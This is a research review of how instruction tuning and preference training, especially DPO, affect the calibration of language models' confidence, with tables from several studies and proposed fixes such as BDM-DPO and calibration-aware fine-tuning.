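Confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave each tuned model a question with an answer already filled in, either as the assistant's own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked the model how likely that answer was to be correct. They repeated this for all four options, so most of the answers presented as the model's own were ones it would not have picked.

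The study measured confidence as P(True), as a percentage, and on a seven-step verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". Confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own than as the user's, by an average of 15.8 points for P(True), 18.1 for percentages and 26.8 for the verbal scale. The four confidences for a single question should add up to 100%, but depending on the measure, they averaged between 198% and 315% for the model's own answers and between 135% and 243% for the user's.

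The direction is surprising because chat models have a reputation for agreeing with users, which would have raised the scores of the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the effect an "ownership bias" and suggest that the model treats an answer in its own turn as one it must have had good reason to give. The same pattern appeared on grade-school math, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without listed options. It also appeared in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, where the gap ranged from 7.6 points for P(True) to 22.2 for the verbal scale.

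In the prompts for percentages and the verbal scale, the wording changed along with the position. The model had to rate "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. This weakens the comparison, because some of the gap could come from the wording.

Independent evidence suggests that attribution does matter. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then let it answer again with its first choice either visible or hidden. They had already corrected its confidence with temperature scaling. Seeing the first choice raised the model's confidence in it by 0.21 and cut its switching rate from 32.5% to 13.1%. When the prompt attributed the visible choice to another model, the effect on switching disappeared (33.2% visible, 31.3% hidden).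 Simple copying doesn't explain the effect, because when the researchers replaced the first answer on a trivial task with a wrong one, the model usually corrected it.

Kumaran and colleagues didn't test base models, so their experiment can't show whether post-training creates this bias. It does support the remedy that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose, which is to paste the model's answer into a new user message and ask for confidence there. The table gives the average ECE over their six models.

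| Condition | P(True) | Percentage | Verbal scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Tuned, plain prompt | 0.272 | 0.549 | 0.453 |
| Tuned, template, model's own answer | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Tuned, template, user's answer | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

When the models are asked directly for their confidence, tuning still accounts for most of the average rise in ECE over the base model, and the chat template accounts for 8% to 30%. Presenting the answer as the user's removes about half of the rise for P(True) and over four fifths when the models state their confidence as a percentage. On the verbal scale, it leaves the tuned models better calibrated than the base models.

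The method needs only one more query and no retraining, but the absolute results are still poor. Only one option in four is correct, so a model that always gave 25% confidence would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.188. With the answer presented as the user's, the average Brier scores are 0.208 for P(True), 0.352 for percentages and 0.181 for the verbal scale. Only the verbal scale beats the constant guess, and narrowly. For most models, then, the method seems to lower inflated confidence more than it helps separate right answers from wrong ones. The two Qwen3 models are the clear exception, with Brier scores of about 0.06 on the verbal scale, down from nearly 0.5. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would measure that separation directly.

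Users may also see something different from these figures. The researchers compared the probabilities of all the possible replies instead of reading the percentage or phrase that the model wrote. They then subtracted how likely each reply was without the question, to correct for a preference for short labels. Someone who asks a chatbot how sure it is gets an answer without that correction.

### Which part of the training

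If changed weights are the main cause, the next question is which training stage changed them. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tracked calibration through training, measuring it on three tasks: predicting ordinary text, completing facts from Wikipedia and answering MMLU questions. In the Pythia family of open base models, calibration generally improved with size and with longer training.

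Supervised fine-tuning reversed this. Zhu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on either Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model, or the same amount of data from volunteers in the OpenAssistant project. Alpaca harmed calibration more, and the harm generally grew with each pass through the data. They suspect that Alpaca's examples are too alike because they were all generated from 175 seed tasks. Calibration suffered less with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of extra ones.

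The researchers then applied PPO to the Alpaca model and found no significant further damage. This is limited evidence about PPO's effects, because PPO started from the setup that had already harmed calibration most, and the researchers used LoRA, which had limited the damage during fine-tuning. GPT-4, rather than people, had ranked the answers for the reward model. A longer PPO run on all the weights might have given quite different results.

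*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. When Qwen3-4B was trained in three ways on identical data, supervised fine-tuning gave well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO made calibration worse. The two results may be compatible. In the newer experiment, the fine-tuning examples were correct answers to the same kinds of questions as the test, so a model that learned the frequencies in those examples should be well calibrated on such questions. Zhu and colleagues trained on general assistant data and tested on something else. The newer experiment also started from an already post-trained model, and its DPO pairs were artificial, with a random wrong label or an empty reply as the rejected answer.

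The six pairs can't settle this, because "instruction-tuned" covers a different mixture of training in each family:

- Meta used supervised fine-tuning and DPO for Llama 3.1. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it also generated examples that teach the model to decline questions it consistently gets wrong.
- The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a larger one, followed by reinforcement learning. The rewards came from human preferences, running code and checking math answers.
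- Alibaba's largest Qwen3 models went through supervised fine-tuning, RLVR and a further round of reinforcement learning that included preference rewards. The 4B and 30B models skipped most of this. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says that they learned to match the outputs of larger siblings, so they may have inherited overconfidence from models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues didn't test.

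The Llama models lost the least calibration, and they are the only ones here trained without reinforcement learning or a teacher model that had undergone it. This suggests that reinforcement learning may harm calibration, but the families also differ in their base models, their data and in other ways. Reward models that score confident wording higher could be part of the cause in the other two families. None of the developers released a version trained without the safety examples, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of harmlessness training. *The Alignment Paradox* separates the training stages by comparing checkpoints of the same model on short open questions.

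## Repeated answers from supervised and preference-trained models

Base models are well calibrated when researchers measure confidence by how often a model repeats an answer. Preference training appears to damage this calibration more than supervised fine-tuning does. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple, 2025) reports both results and offers a theory of why learning to predict text should produce calibrated answers.

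### Counting answers by meaning

Nakkiran and colleagues put each question to a model 50 times at temperature 1, with five solved examples in the prompt. They used simple software, or a second language model where wording varied, to reduce each reply to its core answer and group replies that meant the same thing. They took the largest group's share of the replies as the model's confidence, and counted the model as correct if that group matched the reference answer.

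Suppose a model is asked 50 times for the capital of Australia. It replies "Canberra" 16 times, "It's Canberra" 11 times, "The capital is Canberra" 8 times, "Sydney" 12 times and "Melbourne" 3 times. The first three answers mean the same thing, so they form the largest group, with 35 of the 50 replies. The model's confidence is therefore 70%, although no single wording makes up more than 32%. A calibrated model is right on about 70% of the questions where its largest group has that share.

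### Why predicting text favors calibration

Suppose a base model's largest group of replies has 70% of the probability on many questions, but is correct only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every reply in that group by 0.64, then rescaling so that all the probabilities sum to one, would lower the group's share to 60%. The loss would rise by 0.154 on the 60% of questions where the group was correct and fall by 0.288 on the other 40%, for an average reduction of 0.023 per question. Training that minimizes this loss (cross-entropy, the same loss as in SFT) should tend to make corrections like this.

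The theory covers a whole family of such corrections. If $c$ is the largest group's share, a correction changes the probability of each reply $z$ in that group to

$$\tilde{p}(z \mid x) \propto p(z \mid x)\, e^{\tau(c)}$$

and leaves the other replies alone, apart from the rescaling. The function $\tau$ can take any value from −1 to 1 at each level of confidence. A model is "locally loss-optimal" if no correction in the family would lower its average loss on the questions in the test. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when it is locally loss-optimal. They also prove an approximate version, in which a model that has little to gain from these corrections must be close to calibrated.

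Only that equivalence is fully proved. Showing that real training produces locally loss-optimal models takes two further steps, which are partly conjecture.

One is the assumption that a base model has already made any correction it could easily learn. An earlier theorem about slightly larger networks gives this some support, as does developers' usual practice of stopping training before the loss on held-out text starts to rise.

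The other is that these corrections are easy to learn if the model can predict its own answers. A language model writes one token at a time, so it has to start applying the correction at the first token. Let $g$ be the chance that a reply will end up in the largest group if it continues with a particular token. The correction multiplies that token's probability by

$$1 + (e^{\tau(c)} - 1)\,g$$

before rescaling. With the factor of 0.64 from above, "Canberra" ($g = 1$) is multiplied by 0.64 and "Sydney" ($g = 0$) by 1. An opening such as "The", which leaves the answer at 70% Canberra, is multiplied by 0.75. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the model can compute this if it has access to $g$. They don't prove that training would find that addition.

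A base model should therefore be calibrated on questions where it can predict the distribution of its answers before writing anything, even if it doesn't know which answer is right. To test this prediction, the researchers gave Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes a small amount of extra training to predict their own final answers to grade-school math problems. The models that learned to do this well were also better calibrated.

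The theory guarantees calibration only on questions like those in the training data, and only relative to the answers in that data. If a chatbot wrote the fine-tuning examples, SFT pulls a model toward giving each answer as often as the chatbot does, whether or not the answer is true.

### More than 650 evaluations

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two math sets, GSM8K (grade school) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two factual sets, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Models answered in a few words, in a full sentence or, for math only, after step-by-step reasoning.

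Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in either style. Size made no clear difference, unlike in the multiple-choice studies, where larger base models were better calibrated. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident.

The table gives calibration errors for three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2, using a smoothed version of ECE.

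| Model | Base, few words | Base, sentence | Base, reasoning | Post-trained, few words | Post-trained, sentence | Post-trained, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

The base models' errors for direct answers are very small, at 0.02 to 0.03. The post-trained models' errors of about 0.95 are hard to believe, because a model could only score that badly by giving nearly the same answer every time and nearly always being wrong. Qwen3's chat models normally begin with a marker that opens a block of reasoning, and the score would look like this if the software mistook that marker for the answer. The errors of about 0.5 for sentences could have a similar cause, so these figures are weak evidence of overconfidence.

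### Three stages of one Mistral model

A better test compares Mistral-7B with two public models built on it by the Zephyr project, one trained with only SFT and the other with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models were better calibrated.

The comparison between the SFT and DPO models is cleaner than the one between the base and SFT models. Nakkiran and colleagues gave the base model plain text but used chat templates for the post-trained models, so differences between base and SFT could come from the training, the format, or both. The SFT and DPO models both received the chat format, which leaves DPO as the main difference. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* examined a Llama 3.1 8B model at the same three stages and also found significant overconfidence after DPO. Neither comparison isolates the effect of harmlessness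 data.

Differences in accuracy can still confuse the result. If two models each give the same answer every time they are asked a question, the less accurate model has the larger calibration error. Yang (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, found that raw calibration scores are not robust for comparing models and argues that fair comparisons must account for accuracy. This problem is smaller, but still present, when comparing three versions of one model rather than models from different companies.

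Zhu and colleagues, however, found that SFT harmed calibration on multiple-choice questions. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that SFT raised confidence with little gain in accuracy. Label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the example's token to other tokens, reduced the problem.

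These results don't contradict the theory, which offers no guarantee for Zhu and colleagues' exam questions because they were unlike the training data. The harm also grew with each pass through the data, as one would expect if the model was fitting its examples too closely and its loss on new questions had stopped improving. SFT can preserve calibration, but using cross-entropy doesn't ensure that it will.

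The theory only partly explains the harm from DPO. It gives conditions under which a model should be calibrated, but a model that doesn't meet them may still be calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues write that they have no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR, but that their theory doesn't rule it out. DPO's tendency to sharpen probabilities makes overconfidence plausible, but the evidence for it comes from the experiments. The main theorem extends to any proper scoring rule, so a different training objective could in principle favor calibration too.

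In the abstract of the paper's first version, Nakkiran and colleagues attributed the loss of calibration to "RL instruction-tuning". They changed this to "instruction-tuning procedures" for ICLR 2026, which fits DPO better because DPO isn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense. But they still write in the abstract that these procedures systematically break calibration. That claim is too strong if it includes SFT, because their own SFT model stayed fairly well calibrated.

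### Reasoning before the answer

Step-by-step reasoning also makes calibration much worse on math problems, even in base models with no post-training. The errors of 0.20 to 0.23 in the table come from base models that reasoned first. The same models had errors of about 0.02 or 0.03 when they answered immediately.

The base models were underconfident on GSM8K. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up a much smaller share of the replies, and that share is used as the model's confidence. For example, suppose a model solves a word problem 50 times and gets 72 in 30 of them and a different wrong number in each of the other 20. Its confidence in 72 is 60%, which is far too low if the most common answer is right on nearly every problem of this kind.

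The theory explains this well. A model that needs several steps to solve a problem usually can't predict its final answer before it starts, so it can't shift its first tokens toward the answer it will give most often. Reasoning is useful because it lets the model reach answers it couldn't give immediately, but this also removes the basis for calibration.

The effect of post-training is less clear here. When post-trained models reasoned first, they were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. In all three Qwen3 models in the table, post-training reduced the error when the models reasoned first, from 0.230 to 0.099 in the smallest. Giving the same answer more often can improve an underconfident model's calibration, even if the model becomes somewhat overconfident. A study that let the assistant reason but made the base model answer immediately could therefore badly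 misestimate the effect of post-training.

### The same question in other words

Agreement between replies can also be misleading if it depends on the question's wording. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with Llama 2-Chat on 1,000 factual questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They collected twelve replies per question, either all to one phrasing or spread over several paraphrases. They measured uncertainty by how widely the replies varied in meaning.

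Cox and colleagues report AUROC, which measures only how well uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones, although they call their results calibration.

| Replies per question | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, chat | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One phrasing, twelve replies | 0.875 | 0.792 | 0.778 | 0.681 |
| Two phrasings, six replies each | 0.878 | 0.818 | 0.783 | 0.711 |
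| Six phrasings, two replies each | 0.881 | 0.836 | 0.779 | 0.731 |

With one phrasing, the chat model's AUROC was 8 to 10 points below the base model's. Using six phrasings closed about half the gap and hardly changed the base model's results. The chat model may give the same wrong answer twelve times to one phrasing and a different answer to another, so its uncertainty shows only when the wording changes.

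Temperature scaling mostly can't repair this kind of damage. Paraphrasing recovered some of the lost distinction between right and wrong answers. It required no retraining and, in tests on GPT-3.5, did not lower accuracy.

The claim that the chat model is more sensitive to wording has weaker support. With two phrasings, wording accounted for 32.1% of the variation in the chat model's replies on Natural Questions and 25.5% of the variation in the base model's. Cox and colleagues put the figure for a model unaffected by wording at 16.7%, so the base model was sensitive too. With six phrasings, the two models were only about one percentage point apart. Meta trained Llama 2-Chat with both SFT and RLHF, so the comparison can't show which caused the difference.

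### Long scientific answers

A larger benchmark seems at first to contradict Nakkiran and colleagues. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 long answers from open instruction-tuned and reasoning models to science and math questions. They found that agreement between answers stayed well calibrated across model families. Stated confidence and P(True) gave almost no useful information, because for most models they were high whether the answer was right or wrong.

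The models had different tasks in the two studies. Those tested by Müller and colleagues reasoned at length, with answers averaging 286 to 2,403 tokens depending on the dataset, which leaves more room for answers to differ than a one-word reply does. Müller and colleagues also left base models out of the long-answer test because they handled the task too poorly, so the results can't show whether post-training had made agreement less reliable.

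The scoring was also more forgiving. On multiple-choice questions, the models judged each option separately as correct or incorrect, ten times per option. Three of the four options are wrong, so confidently rejecting an obviously bad one counts as a success. One of the main summaries is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which would be perfect even for a model that was 20 points overconfident at every level. Müller and colleagues also report ECE and calibration plots, so their conclusion doesn't depend on the correlation alone. The benchmark is good evidence that agreement is the most useful of the measures they tried, but weaker evidence that post-training doesn't degrade it.

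Their separate test of token probabilities did include base models. In most model families, though not Mistral's, instruction tuning pushed nearly all the probability onto one answer letter. Among reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral showed the same effect, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 largely kept their base models' calibration or improved on it. Turning a base model into an assistant evidently doesn't have to make it severely overconfident.

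Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training are the cause, but the developers haven't disclosed enough to test this. Imitation may protect calibration better than reinforcement learning does. DeepSeek's smaller R1 models learned by SFT on a larger model's answers. But the smaller Qwen3 models also learned from larger ones, and they were badly overconfident in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' multiple-choice test, so imitation can't be the whole explanation.

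## Confident errors about rare facts under direct preference optimization

Preference training can make a model more certain of an answer without giving it any new information. This matters most for obscure facts, where a low probability is often the only sign that the model is guessing. In tests of five pairs of open models, the finished assistants gave wrong answers with at least 95% confidence 10 to 35 times as often as their base models. Part of that increase comes from how the researchers prompted the models, and the rest comes from several training stages, only one of which is direct preference optimization (DPO).

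### Why preference training sharpens probabilities

In the exact solution of the RLHF objective, the odds between two answers A and B change by a factor that depends only on their reward gap and $\beta$:

$$\frac{\pi_{new}(A)}{\pi_{new}(B)} = \frac{\pi_{ref}(A)}{\pi_{ref}(B)}\,\exp\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and the reward model scores A higher by 0.2, which means that only about 55% of people would prefer A. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of A grow by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, and its probability rises from 60% to 92%. With $\beta = 1$, it would rise only to 65%. If the original 60% was calibrated and people's preference was unrelated to the truth, the model trained with $\beta = 0.1$ is 32 points overconfident.

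Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this "preference collapse", in which the answer that a minority prefers almost disappears. A better reward model would not prevent it. If 51% of people prefer one reply, a perfect reward model scores that reply slightly higher, and a language model that maximized reward with no penalty for drifting from its starting model would give that reply every time. The penalty reduces this effect, but it also carries over the starting model's biases.

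Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a bonus for spreading probability across replies. In the ideal case, the model then gives one reply 51% of the time and the other 49%. Even matching people's preferences exactly isn't calibration, because the model would repeat a popular misconception as often as people preferred it.

DPO aims at the same solution as RLHF, but its loss can push further. Let $\Delta$ be how much the log of the odds between the preferred and the rejected answer has grown since training began. The slope of the loss is

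$$\frac{\partial L_{DPO}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

This is negative for every finite $\Delta$, so a wider gap always lowers the loss. The gradient shrinks as the gap widens, with $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ falling from 0.5 at the start to 0.12 when $\beta\Delta$ reaches 2 and 0.02 when it reaches 4.

How far the gap grows depends on the labels. If 100 people compared the same two answers and 55 chose A, the other 45 labels would stop the gap from growing past $\beta\Delta = 0.2$. With $\beta = 0.1$, that is the same move from 60% to 92%. If the pair has only one label, no opposing label limits the gap, even when the label is wrong. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a single mislabeled pair can drive DPO's probability ratio toward infinity.

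The slope of the DPO loss never reaches zero, but the SFT loss on a single example also keeps falling until the answer has a probability of 100%. *Know When You're Wrong* argues that SFT pulls the model toward the frequencies of answers in its data, while the DPO loss depends only on the gap between two answers and so sets no target for their actual probabilities. DPO can widen the gap by making the rejected answer less likely, without making the preferred one more likely. These properties of the loss make overconfidence plausible, but they don't prove that training on one set of replies will raise a model's confidence about unrelated facts.

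*Forward versus Backward* (2026) reports that a model flagged 67.8% of its own errors in a verification step before direct preference optimization (DPO) and about 45% afterwards. This may be a sign that DPO makes models worse at recognizing their own errors, but it also made the model more accurate, so the remaining errors may have been harder to catch.

### Wrong answers at 95% confidence

*The Alignment Paradox*, from researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, reports the largest test of this on factual questions. The researchers put 22,267 questions to five base models and their instruction-tuned versions. They took 9,758 questions from TriviaQA and 12,509 from PopQA, which is built from the Wikidata database and includes many obscure subjects. Each model gave its most likely answer, and the researchers used token probability, corrected for length, as its confidence. Software marked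 an answer correct if it matched any accepted name.

Each cell gives the base model's result and then the tuned model's. "Confident" means a confidence of at least 95%. The last column is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Confident wrong answers | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% / 41.6% | 0.097 / 0.378 | 97 / 1,366 | 3.9% / 24.8% |
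| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% / 37.9% | 0.042 / 0.400 | 50 / 1,768 | 2.6% / 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% / 45.6% | 0.018 / 0.262 | 38 / 596 | 2.6% / 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% / 47.6% | 0.017 / 0.264 | 56 / 560 | 3.2% / 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% / 43.4% | 0.066 / 0.371 | 104 / 2,061 | 3.7% / 23.5% |

The increases of 10 to 35 times start from very small numbers and partly reflect that the tuned models gave two to four times as many confident answers overall, including many more correct ones. The last column is a fairer measure. A calibrated model would be wrong on at most 5% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence or more. All five base models met that standard, while the tuned models were wrong on 11% to 26%. A confident answer was 3 to 10 times as likely to be wrong after tuning, which is still a serious problem for anyone who uses a confidence threshold to decide which answers to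 check.

Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed that 493 were real mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-8B named Saskatoon as the capital of Saskatchewan with 98.7% confidence (the capital is Regina). On PopQA, confident errors were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages had between 10 and 10,000 views a month.

When Mistral-7B was confidently wrong on PopQA, the right answer was often not a close second choice. The first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 42 among the possible next tokens, compared with 6 on the better-known facts in TriviaQA.

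Asking the same question again leaves many of these errors undetected. At a temperature of 0.7, Mistral-7B repeated 68% of its confident errors and Qwen3-8B repeated 72%. Among confident answers, agreement between samples separated right from wrong barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Qwen3-8B. This is partly due to how the researchers selected the answers, since an answer with a very high token probability will usually come up again whether it is right or wrong.

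### How much the prompts explain

The researchers gave the base models two solved examples before each question. They gave the tuned models no examples, and put the question in each model's chat template with an instruction to reply with only a name. To test how much the format mattered, they also gave three tuned models a plain prompt. The table shows the number of confident errors.

| Model | Base, two examples | Tuned, chat template | Tuned, plain prompt |
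|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

With the plain prompt, the tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. Switching to that prompt removed 49% of the increase for Mistral, 66% for Qwen3 and 85% for Llama, so these counts don't support the paper's conclusion that changes to the weights account for most of the increase. The format mattered much less in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' test on MMLU, where it accounted for about a sixth of the rise in ECE.

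The plain prompt also differed from the base models' prompt, although the paper describes the two as identical. It left out the two solved examples and the instruction to reply with only a name. Either omission could have changed how the tuned models phrased their answers, and therefore their measured confidence. A cleaner test would give the base and tuned models the same two examples.

The results also vary between runs, and the paper doesn't explain why. On the same questions, confident errors by Qwen3-8B rose 35-fold in the main results but only 10-fold in the format test.

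The effect on accuracy is even less certain. Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points in the main results but rose by 9 to 15 points in the appendix's breakdown by dataset. On TriviaQA, for example, Mistral-7B went from 45.1% to 59.6%. Differences in format could explain some of this, since software that looks for a name can score a short completion and a more conversational reply differently. Both sets of results show many more confident errors and a much higher ECE after tuning, so those findings are more trustworthy than any conclusion about lost knowledge.

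### Stage by stage in Tulu 3

The researchers used Tulu 3 to find out which training stage caused the problem, because the Allen Institute for AI, which built the model on Llama 3.1 8B, released a version after every stage. Its answers stayed about three tokens long throughout, so length can't explain the changes.

| Stage | Confident and correct | Confident and wrong | Number wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
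|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.28% | 63 | 4.1% |
| After SFT | 13.3% | 1.16% | 258 | 8.1% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.79% | 621 | 11.6% |
| After RLVR | 24.6% | 3.83% | 852 | 13.5% |

DPO accounted for the largest part of the increase in confident errors, 363 of 789. But SFT caused the largest rise in the share of confident answers that were wrong, roughly doubling it. RLVR made things worse again, although it rewards correct answers.

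The first token's probabilities also sharpened at each stage. The average gap between the top two logits grew from 1.26 in the base model to 2.02 after RLVR. With those gaps, the top token is 3.5 and 7.6 times as likely as the runner-up, respectively. DPO contributed to this sharpening, which began before DPO and continued after it.

The evidence that DPO is responsible seems much stronger in a second set of checkpoints, the Zephyr models built on Mistral-7B. Confident errors fell from 186 in the base model to 13 after SFT, then rose about 50-fold to 655 after DPO. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that these models' sampled answers were miscalibrated after DPO.

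The figure of 13 is misleading, however, because the SFT model answered in sentences of about 11 tokens. Ordinary words such as "the" or "official" often have probabilities of 70% to 85%, which pull the average below 95% even if the model assigns the fact itself a high probability. With the threshold at 80%, the SFT model made 1,473 confident errors, slightly more than the base model's 1,341.

None of these stages separates safety training from the rest, but one smaller experiment comes closer. Researchers took Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained, and trained it with DPO for one pass over 3,000 preference pairs. The pairs came either from UltraFeedback, a general set of AI-scored replies, or from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

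| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Confident errors | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 1,615 | 0.357 | 47.8% |
| After UltraFeedback | 1,630 | 0.377 | 47.2% |
| After Anthropic's data | 1,718 | 0.362 | 47.5% |

The Anthropic data led to more confident errors but a smaller rise in ECE, and all the differences are small. Because the data is mixed, the role of the harmlessness examples remains unclear, but the result shows that a short round of DPO adds little overconfidence to a model that is already overconfident.

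### Limiting the gap

Changes to prompting or decoding removed few confident errors without also losing correct answers. In one test, the researchers told Qwen3-8B to reply "I do not know" if it wasn't completely confident. This eliminated 75% of its confident errors but also 35% of its confident correct answers. Because correct answers are much more common, at the rates in the main results the instruction would lose about 1,790 correct answers while preventing about 1,320 errors.

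The researchers therefore changed the DPO loss. In their version, BDM-DPO, the gap between the preferred and rejected answers stops affecting the loss once it reaches a ceiling:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\min(\beta\Delta,\; M_{max})\big)\right], \qquad M_{max} = M_0 \exp\left(-\gamma\,\frac{H}{\ln |V|}\right)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the starting model's first-token distribution, a measure of how widely probability is spread across possible tokens, and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With the paper's main settings ($M_0 = 3.8$, $\gamma = 1$), the ceiling is 3.8 when the starting model is certain and falls to 1.4 when every token is equally likely. Once a pair reaches its ceiling, it stops changing the weights. This is meant to allow less sharpening where the starting model was unsure.

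With $\beta = 0.1$, even the lowest ceiling lets the odds between two replies grow about a million-fold, although a long reply spreads that change over many tokens.

An earlier method, IPO, sets a target for the gap. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), its loss is the squared difference between $\beta\Delta$ and one half, so training narrows the gap when it exceeds the target. IPO avoided DPO's overfitting in a small synthetic experiment.

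To test BDM-DPO, the researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for up to ten passes over the 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Each cell lists the standard DPO result first, then the BDM-DPO result.

| Passes over the data | Confident errors | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 / 1,591 | 0.282 / 0.279 | 47.6% / 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 / 1,612 | 0.324 / 0.291 | 46.8% / 47.5% |
| 5 | 2,045 / 1,610 | 0.354 / 0.298 | 45.8% / 47.5% |
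| 8 | 2,409 / 1,559 | 0.391 / 0.332 | 43.8% / 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 / 1,480 | 0.410 / 0.363 | 42.9% / 47.6% |

After one pass, the ceiling made almost no difference. By the eighth pass, it had cut confident errors by 35% and prevented a loss of almost four points in accuracy. This is good evidence that long DPO training on a small dataset does harm and that a ceiling limits the harm. It is weaker evidence about shorter training, and the experiment was a deliberate stress test that repeated 3,000 pairs ten times.

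ECE kept rising even with the ceiling. Accuracy stayed at 47.6%, so if the model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence must have risen by about eight points. The ceiling seems to keep many wrong answers from exceeding 95% confidence while confidence below that level continues to grow. The ECE figures may be unreliable, because the paper reports 0.282 for the one-pass DPO run in this comparison and 0.377 for the same run in another.

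Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2, which ties the model more closely to its starting point, may be a simpler option. At that setting, standard DPO made 1,595 confident errors after one pass, and BDM-DPO made 1,593. The researchers didn't report whether a higher $\beta$ also works over eight or ten passes. On Qwen3-8B, where DPO didn't widen the gap between the top logits, the ceiling didn't help.

### Fine-tuning after preference training

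Developers can also leave preference training unchanged and repair the model afterwards. *Know When You're Wrong* did this for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using ordinary SFT on seven tasks. Average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034, and AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879.

Training the model on the original solutions to grade-school math problems cut its accuracy on them from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training it on its own correct solutions raised accuracy to 94.6%.

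*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* develops this kind of repair further. Xiao and some new coauthors argue that preference collapse carries over to multiple-choice questions, so a model that has learned to strongly favor one reply over another also puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not it is correct. They didn't test that link directly, but all four of their preference-trained models were clearly overconfident.

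The team's basic method, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), is SFT on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, with a loss that counts only the correct letter. The stronger version, RCFT, also trains on the text of the question and adds a term for calibration. It repeats these steps on each pass:

1. Sort the training questions into bins by the model's confidence in its top option.
2. Calculate the share of top options in each bin that are correct.
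3. Set that share as the target for the top option, and divide the rest among the other options in their existing order.
4. Update the model to predict the training text while moving its probabilities toward the targets.

Suppose the model assigns four options probabilities of 93%, 5%, 1% and 1%, and 65% of the top options in that bin are correct. The target for the first option becomes 65%, and the other three share the remaining 35%.

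The table shows results on 2,000 test questions from the same three datasets as the training questions.

| Model | ECE before | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, CFT | ECE, RCFT | Accuracy before | Accuracy, CFT | Accuracy, RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.090 | 62.3% | 64.1% | 83.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 43.4% | 44.8% | 60.2% |
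| OLMo 2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.099 | 62.1% | 66.1% | 85.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.098 | 63.3% | 65.1% | 83.0% |

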